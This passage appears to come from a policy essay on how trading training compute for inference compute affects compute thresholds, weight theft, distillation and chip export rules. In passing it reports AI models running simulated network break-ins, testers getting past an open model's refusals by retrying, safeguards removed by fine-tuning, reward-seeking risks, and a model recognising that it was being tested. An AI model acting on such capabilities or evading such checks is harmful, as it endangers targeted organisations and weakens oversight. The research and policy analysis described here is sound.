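The two smaller actors gain a capability they could not otherwise afford. The largest actor would choose the cheaper training only if it expected to run fewer than 3.1 million tasks, because beyond that the extra $29 per task adds up to more than the $90 million saved on training. Selling the results does not help the smaller actors much, because their customers would have to value each task at more than $30, while a rival with the better-trained model could charge just over $1.

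How much the exchange widens access therefore depends on how many tasks an actor needs to run. Breaking into a few dozen computer networks takes few tasks, while checking every customer's software for flaws takes many. For uses with few tasks, the exchange makes the capability affordable sooner. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year and that compute per dollar rises 1.3-fold. Together, these trends cut the training cost 3.9-fold a year, so a tenfold saving puts a capability within reach of a given budget about 20 months earlier.

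Smaller actors can reach a capability sooner by using less compute for training and more for inference, but this does not necessarily shorten the time governments have to prepare. If the leaders do the same, they also reach the capability about 20 months earlier, and the gap between them and the smaller actors stays the same. The gap shrinks only if the leaders don't make this trade, for example because they are building a service for millions of users and have no interest in a model that costs $30 per task.

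The performance effect also remains, because the richest actor can spend $30 per task on the model that cost $100 million to train. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A smaller actor can thus match what the leader offers at ordinary prices, but when both spend the same amount per task, the leader does better, except on tasks that both do almost perfectly.

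### Experiments before the final run

The first developer to reach a capability does not know which methods will work and has to find out by training many models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Serving paying users took 27 per cent of this. The other 73 per cent, about $6.5 billion, went on training, research, free users and other uses, and the newspaper does not give separate figures for these.

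Experiments also compete with the final training run for chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and test new ideas. Josh You considers this one reason OpenAI did not attempt such a run.

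Barnett measured how much computation it takes to develop a new training method by listing 36 methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, then adding up the computation used in the training runs reported in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 80,000 times as much. A quarter of the methods needed almost no training because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, although some of these needed many chips for a short test.

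Barnett then asked how many of the methods could have been developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible on no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically. However, among methods that needed a significant amount of training, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

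Barnett's cost figures for single methods are small compared with the billions that a leading developer spends on training and research, partly because they cover only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas and most of the work of checking that a method still helps in a much larger model. The study also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all reinforcement learning methods. A developer trying to be first pays for much of the search for methods that work. A follower can read about the methods that worked and already knows that the goal is possible.

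For this reason, making the final run cheaper lowers the cost of being first by less than it appears to. If the final run makes up a fifth of the total cost, cutting its cost tenfold saves 18 per cent of the total. The saving is larger when the new method also makes the experiments cheaper, as a better training algorithm would. Using more computation at run time makes some experiments more expensive, because researchers have to run each trial model at length to test it.

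### Reinforcement learning with a model that is expensive to run

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic (2N FLOP per token, against 6N for learning from each token) but can take most of the chip time. If the chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed when learning and 10 per cent when generating, generation takes 62 per cent of the chip time.

A developer who reduces pre-training compute and relies on longer reasoning instead needs more compute for every attempt. Suppose one model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, has 100 billion active parameters and uses 5,000 tokens per attempt. Another takes 10²⁴ FLOP, has 32 billion active parameters and uses 70,000 tokens per attempt. That is 14 times as many tokens, in line with the corrected figure from Ruiloba Portilla's data. Excluding attention, one attempt takes 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with the larger model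 and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ with the smaller. The smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, but its extra inference compute equals that saving after about 650 million attempts.

The less capable model may also need more attempts. A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem and adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts gets at least one right answer on 97 per cent of problems, while a model that succeeds on 2 per cent does so on only 28 per cent of problems, so most of its attempts are wasted.

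Loops also raise the cost of each attempt, while overtraining a small model lowers it. The trade-off between training and inference therefore only partly holds for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, because inference makes up a large part of their training.

### Ord's second argument: inference during training

Toby Ord distinguishes two ways that extra inference could raise capabilities. Developers can use it when the finished model works for customers, or they can use it to train new models. Ruiloba Portilla summarises the second approach as having a model work longer to produce better answers, training a successor of similar size on those answers, and repeating the process. This procedure, also called iterated distillation and amplification, resembles how DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

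AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network that proposed moves almost at random. At each turn, a tree search like the one in Hex simulated about 1,600 continuations and found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The next search used the improved network and so found better moves, which became the next training data.

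In its first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero used more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic for inference, choosing moves in games against itself. It played 4.9 million games, which took roughly 1.6 trillion forward passes, assuming about 200 moves per game and one use of the network per simulation. The network learned from about 1.4 billion positions. If learning from a position takes three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, this was equivalent to about 4 billion passes.

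With this kind of training, the developer pays for the inference once, and the new model can give the better answer without repeating the search. Serving costs need not rise, whereas they do rise when a model reasons for longer on each task. But the new model does not always learn everything that the search adds. A later, larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

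Go's rules also determine who has won, whereas most tasks lack such a reliable check. Without one, the model could learn a flawed judge's errors, and each round of training would build on the last. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a training loop are in place, since models are becoming smaller and inference cheaper, but public data do not show whether developers are running one.

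### Do limits on training compute still work?

Several rules and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The cost column gives estimates based on DeepSeek-V3, which used 2.79 million chip-hours for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Consequence | Cost of a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | $17 million |
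| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents | $170 million |
| Proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training | $1.7 million |
| The same proposal | 10²² FLOP | Declaration, approval and oversight | $17,000 |

The proposal would also prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which would cover large-scale reinforcement learning. The EU's limit creates a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate models below the limit.

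The laws differ on what counts as training. A recital of the EU act includes the generation of synthetic data, so compute for a self-play loop like AlphaGo Zero's would count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, so a developer might argue that compute used to generate text with an older model is not part of the new model's training compute. Neither law counts the inference that users pay for after release.

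Ord argues that this last omission could make the limits much less useful. If a developer can get more capability for its money from inference, it can keep training below the limit and spend the rest of its budget on inference. Ruiloba Portilla describes the worry that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Inference would have to make up for a thousandfold difference in training, which Villalobos and Atkinson considered possible only on tasks where software can check answers cheaply.

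Ruiloba Portilla replies that the limits remain useful because, given the plateaus described earlier, a developer that wants the best performance still needs more training compute. But newer models usually level off later and at higher scores, and Ruiloba Portilla accepts that anyone setting a limit should allow for the extra capability that inference can add.

The plateaus are good evidence that inference can't replace training indefinitely, but they don't show that a particular limit on training compute is low enough. A model that levels off far below the best one may still be able to break into a hospital's network, and it would have to be tested to find out. A fixed limit also prevents fewer capabilities each year as training methods improve. If the training compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in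 a little over two years, even without extra inference.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Figures released by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 show that many capable models already fall below California's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. These training totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

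At the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million, less than 3 per cent of the $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent in half a year on everything except serving paying users. Anthropic's real cost per FLOP is not public, but the gap is so large that a typical final run almost certainly wasn't its main expense. The compute used in a single run is therefore a poor measure of what it costs to be at the frontier.

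Anthropic credits mainly better algorithms, rather than extra inference. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Smaller runs alone would not let a newcomer repeat what Anthropic did.

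The disclosure was part of a debate about replacing compute with another measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's pre-training losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had made specified progress in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November.

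In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss values and objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures in the table come from 机器之心. Capability is the score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
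| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is far more capable. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

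These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from inference. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and o1 also generates long reasoning before it answers. The 15.5-point gap between them therefore reflects both additional training compute, which the compute limits cover, and additional inference compute, which they do not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise added a mode for longer reasoning. Separating the two effects would require testing each model at the same series of token budgets.

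### Lower limits, other measures and rules for companies

The simplest fix is to lower the limit. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ for large developers, according to IT之家, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If algorithms improve threefold each year, this tenfold reduction offsets about two years of progress. Another tenfold reduction, to 10²⁴ FLOP or about $1.7 million per run, would account for developers who replace training with inference on ordinary language tasks. But the rule would then apply to many companies whose models pose no unusual danger.

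A limit based on loss has a clear advantage over one based on compute because it would treat models with the same loss alike. A compute limit can ban a small, overtrained model and allow a larger one with the same loss, as in the earlier worked example. A loss limit would also account for better pre-training methods, because loss measures their result.

However, loss is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve that problem, but it would still omit reasoning. Pachocki also lists this omission as a weakness, according to Mint's *Explained*.

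Kaplan has two further objections, according to 机器之心. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the learning rate at the end of pre-training. They might also respond to a limit by using much more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can lead a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated alignment audit, scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest, with lower scores meaning less misaligned behaviour. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

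Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how it was developed. Kaplan proposes combining loss with benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would have access to unreleased models. Unlike a compute limit, these tests can be applied only once there is a model to test, and they can miss capabilities the model doesn't show.

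They also need a stated inference budget. In the AISI study described earlier, raising the token limit twentyfold let models complete hacking tasks of about 14 hours, up from 2. A test at the lower limit would have missed most of that ability. Evaluators could publish scores at several budgets, up to what an attacker might pay for one valuable target. They should also allow for falling prices. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a test meant to cover the next twelve months has to spend 13 times what an attacker can afford today.

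A third approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. SB 53 does this in part. It applies only to developers that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. A rule could drop the compute threshold and apply to any company whose total spending on computing or AI research exceeds a set amount. Anthropic, which spent $8.9 billion in half a year, would clearly qualify, however little compute any single model took. Such a rule would cover experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and models that the company uses only internally.

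A spending rule would not cover the $12 million actor in the earlier example, which spends $10 million on training and makes up the difference at run time on 67,000 tasks. A 10²⁵ limit would not cover it either, because its training run takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the assumed price. The proposed 10²⁴ limit would cover it, but to enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find a run that 1,000 chips can finish in about seven months.

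## Why does high serving cost affect the spread of a finished model differently?

A developer pays to train a model and to run it. Someone who steals the finished weights, or downloads them if they are published, pays only to run the model. A high serving cost is therefore the main obstacle for a copier who wants to use the model heavily, but it barely hinders one who needs only a few tasks done.

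### What developers and copiers pay

Suppose two models are equally capable, but one costs $100 million to train and $1 per task to run, while the other costs $10 million to train and $10 per task to run. The second costs a tenth as much to develop, but anyone who copies it pays ten times as much to use it.

| Tasks | Develop and run the heavily trained model | Develop and run the lightly trained model | Copy and run the heavily trained model | Copy and run the lightly trained model |
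|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 million | $101 million | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10 million | $110 million | $110 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 billion | $1.1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

For a developer, a lightly trained model is cheaper up to 10 million tasks. For someone who copies the finished model, the lightly trained one always costs ten times as much to run, but this matters only at high volume. The difference is $9,000 for 1,000 tasks and $9 billion for a billion.

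Copying a model saves the cost of training it, and this saving is the same however much the copier uses the model. For the lightly trained model, the saving is half of the developer's total cost at a million tasks but 0.1 per cent at a billion. Above about 11 million tasks, a company with a free copy of that model would spend less overall if it developed the more heavily trained model itself, at a training cost of $100 million.

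### Ord's argument about stolen and published weights

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies this reasoning to theft. Suppose developers stop increasing training compute at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and instead use 100 times as much inference compute per task. A thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord notes that this cost falls about fourfold a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today could be repeated for about $6 million in two years. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone who used the model on the scale of today's leading services.

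The same applies to published weights. The developer has already paid for the training, but each user has to pay for inference, so an open-weight model that needs a great deal of inference to perform well is expensive for everyone who runs it. Ord therefore expects such models to be less useful to the public and less dangerous.

Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model show that the share of compute saved by copying the weights depends on how many answers the model produces. He assumes 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, or 100,000 after the hundredfold increase. By the formulas in the first section, 10 billion of these longer answers would take 33 times as much compute as training did, so copying the weights would save 3 per cent of the total. A million such answers would take a three-hundredth of the training compute, and copying would save 99.7 per cent.

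Ord revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which says that high inference costs would only "somewhat" lower the value of weights. The paper makes an exception for actors who want high performance on a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons. These actors can afford a lot of inference on each task, so a shift towards inference makes more models good enough for their purpose and therefore worth stealing.

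Even for heavy users, stolen weights are probably worth more than the argument implies. Their value is taken to be what the thief would otherwise spend on training, but a criminal group with no researchers could not train a replacement however much it spent. The cost of the final training run also excludes earlier experiments, which can cost far more. And a thief does not have to pay for long reasoning on every task. Ord points out that users can spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematics problem and the usual amount on everything else. A thief can do the same, unless the cost comes from the model's design, as it does with loops.

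### Is a small number of tasks really affordable?

In the simulated break-in described earlier, which AISI reported in December 2026, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, thirty attempts would cost about $5,000.

A thief would probably pay more than OpenAI's customers do, because a private server with one user loses the savings from batching. But renting 64 chips for a day would cost about $3,100 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, which is little for anyone who expects a large ransom.

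The test's conditions limit what it can show about success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results do not apply to the public versions of the models, because the safeguards were off. But a copier who holds the weights can often remove the safeguards, and so is in a similar position to the testers. The other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. No security staff responded to it, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked recent updates. An error in the router's settings also let the model reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones in front of them. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing systems.

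The test is good evidence that a few attempts are affordable, so cost is unlikely to stop an attacker who targets a well-defended company. But it is weak evidence that those attempts would succeed.

### Copying the weights or training an equivalent

Good security around a model's weights prevents copying, but a capability can also spread when another developer trains an equivalent model. Copying requires the weights and enough chips to run them, while training an equivalent model requires data, chips for training and knowledge of the method.

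Suppose finding the right method for either of the two models above costs $50 million in experiments. The table shows what another actor would have to pay before running its first task.

| What the actor already has | Heavily trained model | Lightly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150 million | $60 million |
| The method | $100 million | $10 million |
| The weights | $0 | $0 |

A rival that knows the method but doesn't have the weights must still spend $100 million to train the heavily trained model, but only $10 million to train the lightly trained one. Cheaper training therefore means a developer gains less by guarding the weights and more by guarding the method. Methods are hard to guard because employees change jobs and researchers publish papers. Barnett found that about half of a set of published methods could have been developed on eight chips, which suggests that rivals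 could also discover many of them independently.

Knowing how to use inference well may be the most valuable part of the method. Ord observes that getting past the plateaus described earlier takes substantial work by scientists and engineers. A thief who gets the weights without the software and know-how for long tasks may therefore get less out of the model than its developer does. The thief also has only that version unless they can improve it, while a developer who knows the method can train a successor.

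Weight security remains important even when training is cheap, because a $10 million training run is within reach of a government or a well-funded company but not of most criminals. The figures also hold only if the lightly trained model is cheap to produce. As the previous section explained, reinforcement learning with a model that reasons at length can use up much of the saving. Securing the weights protects against actors who can't train a model, but a developer worried about rival laboratories also has to protect its methods.

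### Smaller files, fine-tuning and distillation

Methods that raise serving costs can make the weights easier to steal. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, the model with less pre-training had 32 billion parameters and the other had 100 billion. If neither is a mixture of experts, storing the weights at 4 bits per parameter takes 16 gigabytes for the smaller model and 50 for the larger. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 21 minutes and 67 minutes, respectively.

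That difference would rarely decide whether a theft succeeds, but the difference between gigabytes and terabytes might. At the same speed, the 1.4-terabyte file of Kimi K3, Moonshot's mixture of experts, would take 31 hours to copy, which would give a security team more time to notice. A mixture of experts saves training compute but makes the file larger, so the objection about file size applies to long reasoning and loops but not to mixtures of experts.

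Cheap fine-tuning is a stronger objection, because it lets someone who copies a model add abilities that the original developer left out or blocked. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not last through fine-tuning.

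Further training can also lower the serving cost itself. In the distillation example from the section on falling costs, going from 100 billion active parameters to 10 billion took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the chip price assumed above, that costs about $44,000 if the chips work as efficiently as in ordinary training, or about $180,000 if they run at a fifth of that efficiency while generating text. A copier who wants to run the model heavily can do this once and then use about a tenth as much computation per token, with some loss of quality. When the weights are public, one team can distill the model and publish the result for everyone.

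An actor can also distill a company's model without its weights, by buying many answers from it and training another model on them. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro on shorter prompts, 10 billion tokens cost $100,000. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, finds that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. It recommends penalizing those who do it illicitly.

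A high serving cost makes this kind of copying more expensive, but the copier pays that cost only once, to generate the training text. If each answer costs ten times as much, the text costs $1 million instead of $100,000. After that, the new model may give similar answers with less computation. It will not always match the original. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had a much lower rating without search. A provider can also refuse suspicious customers, which it can't do once someone has the weights.

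### Renting chips

Someone who copies a finished model does not need to own chips to run it. An eight-chip server rents for $16 an hour at the same assumed price, so an actor with a few tasks can rent one for a weekend for less than $800.

Users of published models do not have to manage a server, because hosting companies run the model for many customers at once and sell tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of running open-weight models and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models on its hacking tests. A simulated attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also the least successful of these models, and got less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

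Thieves cannot easily get these savings. They would have to upload the secret weights to rented machines or run them privately, and few would want to attract enough customers to fill large batches. The same model can therefore cost a thief far more per token than it costs the developer. A high serving cost is a bigger barrier to using stolen weights than to using published ones, though it does little to stop a thief who needs to run only a few tasks.

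### A laptop, a small firm and a state

Memory is the first limit on running a model on a laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the cache for a 100,000-token document adds 6.6 gigabytes. Together they fit on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory but not on one with 16. The weights of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of more than forty 32-gigabyte laptops.

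Long reasoning is also slow on such a machine. If its memory bandwidth is 100 gigabytes per second, the Qwen model can produce at most about seven tokens per second, even with a short context. A million reasoning tokens would take more than a day and a half. Someone with a single valuable task may accept that wait, but the model has to be small, and small models often stop improving before they solve the hardest tasks.

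A small firm can rent the memory it needs but may not have enough work to keep the hardware busy. Renting an eight-chip server continuously costs about $140,000 a year. Renting 64 chips, the smallest group that Moonshot recommends for K3, costs $1.1 million. A firm with a few dozen employees will usually pay less by buying tokens from a host. Running its own server makes sense mainly if its data must stay private or if the server stays busy.

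Long documents and long reasoning quickly use up the capacity of a firm's server. In the earlier example, eight B200 chips running Llama 3 70B could handle 42 requests at once, each 100,000 tokens long. If a less trained model needed 14 times as many reasoning tokens, each request would occupy its place on the server for about 14 times as long, so the 42 places together would complete only about as many requests in a given time as three did before.

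A state can afford all of this, so its limit is the number of chips it can get. With 100,000 B200 chips it could run about 525,000 of those long requests at once, or 50,000 if each took up a million tokens. Ord makes the same point about a new model's developer. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. That matters greatly to a state that wants to automate its civil service or monitor a whole population, but very little to an intelligence agency with twenty targets.

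### Why American firms use Chinese models

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is the best current evidence that running costs affect how widely a finished model spreads. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that these models are already common across the American economy and companies choose them for their cost, the freedom to adapt them and performance close to that of the best models.

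*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives figures from the congressional report. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American tokens sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share covers only one service and excludes models that companies run on their own machines. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

The difference in cost per task can be smaller or larger. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, a 2.5-fold difference. In another pair, it paid $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference.

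These companies pay for training only through whatever a host may include in its price, so they compare models mainly by quality and running cost. A Chinese model that was 30 times cheaper per token but needed 30 times as many tokens per task would have no price advantage. Airbnb also gave a reason besides cost, telling the committees that closed models offered less flexibility than open ones. DoorDash, the food delivery company, said it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks model files for tampering.

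These models may also be hard to remove once companies adopt them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies use them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees warn that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as happened with Chinese telecoms equipment. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

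### The American rule on rented chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits access to the chips needed to run models as well as to train them. It targets companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or other countries under US arms restrictions. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips.

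The Commerce Department had previously advised that the older controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also notes that the department had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed a new law.

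The rule applies to chips already installed. The operator of a foreign data centre needs permission to start using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies.

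A high serving cost makes this limit more restrictive for large services. If a model needs ten times as much computation per task, 750 chips can do only as much work as 75 did before. But 750 chips are still plenty for a small number of tasks, since they could run Kimi K3 in eleven groups of 64. They could also finish a training run like DeepSeek-V3's in about five months. The limit therefore restricts large-scale use far more than a few valuable tasks or a moderately sized training run.

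Inference may also be easier to divide than training. Ord notes that it can be spread over many locations, while training benefits from having the chips in one place. The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share computing resources or workloads. Whether a company can stay under the limit by dividing its inference will depend largely on whether officials treat centres that answer separate requests for it as linked.

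A developer with few chips can also spread its model by publishing the weights. When an American firm runs a Chinese model on American servers, the firm or its host supplies the chips and pays for inference. The rule can reduce how many customers a Chinese company serves itself and may slow the training of its next model, but it does not stop Americans from running a model that is already public.

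### Benefits, risks and what holds for both

People who favour wide access stress what users can do with their own copy of the weights. According to AISI, users can keep their data private, adapt the model, pay only for computation and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Uren finds the congressional report vague about security risks and argues that the United States should build competitive open models of its own. The committees also recommend this, along with public computing power and shared facilities for testing models, but they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems.

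AISI also stresses the risks of open models, which developers can't monitor, update or recall once the weights are public. Users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for models released in 2025. Defenders therefore have four to seven months to prepare before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

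A high serving cost reduces large-scale uses of a model, both beneficial and harmful, but barely affects small-scale ones, so it does not settle this dispute in either side's favour. At $10 per task, answering ten questions a day for each of 100,000 schoolchildren would cost $10 million a day, and sending a personalised fraudulent message to each of a million people would also cost $10 million. Thirty attempts to break into a company would cost $300. The benefits of open models come mostly from many people using them every day, while some of the worst misuse may take only a few tasks. High serving costs could therefore prevent more of the benefit than of the most serious harm.

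Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and the cost of running a given capability usually falls severalfold a year. A model that only a large company can afford to run at scale at release may be affordable to a small firm two years later. Whoever decides whether to publish the weights should therefore judge both the benefits and the risks at the later cost.

Access to chips will remain important for anyone who wants to use a model heavily, whether or not its weights are published. A school or hospital without its own servers benefits from a published model only if someone hosts it at a price it can afford. Public computing could help. A host can also watch for misuse and refuse customers, which the original developer cannot do when someone runs the model on a private server.
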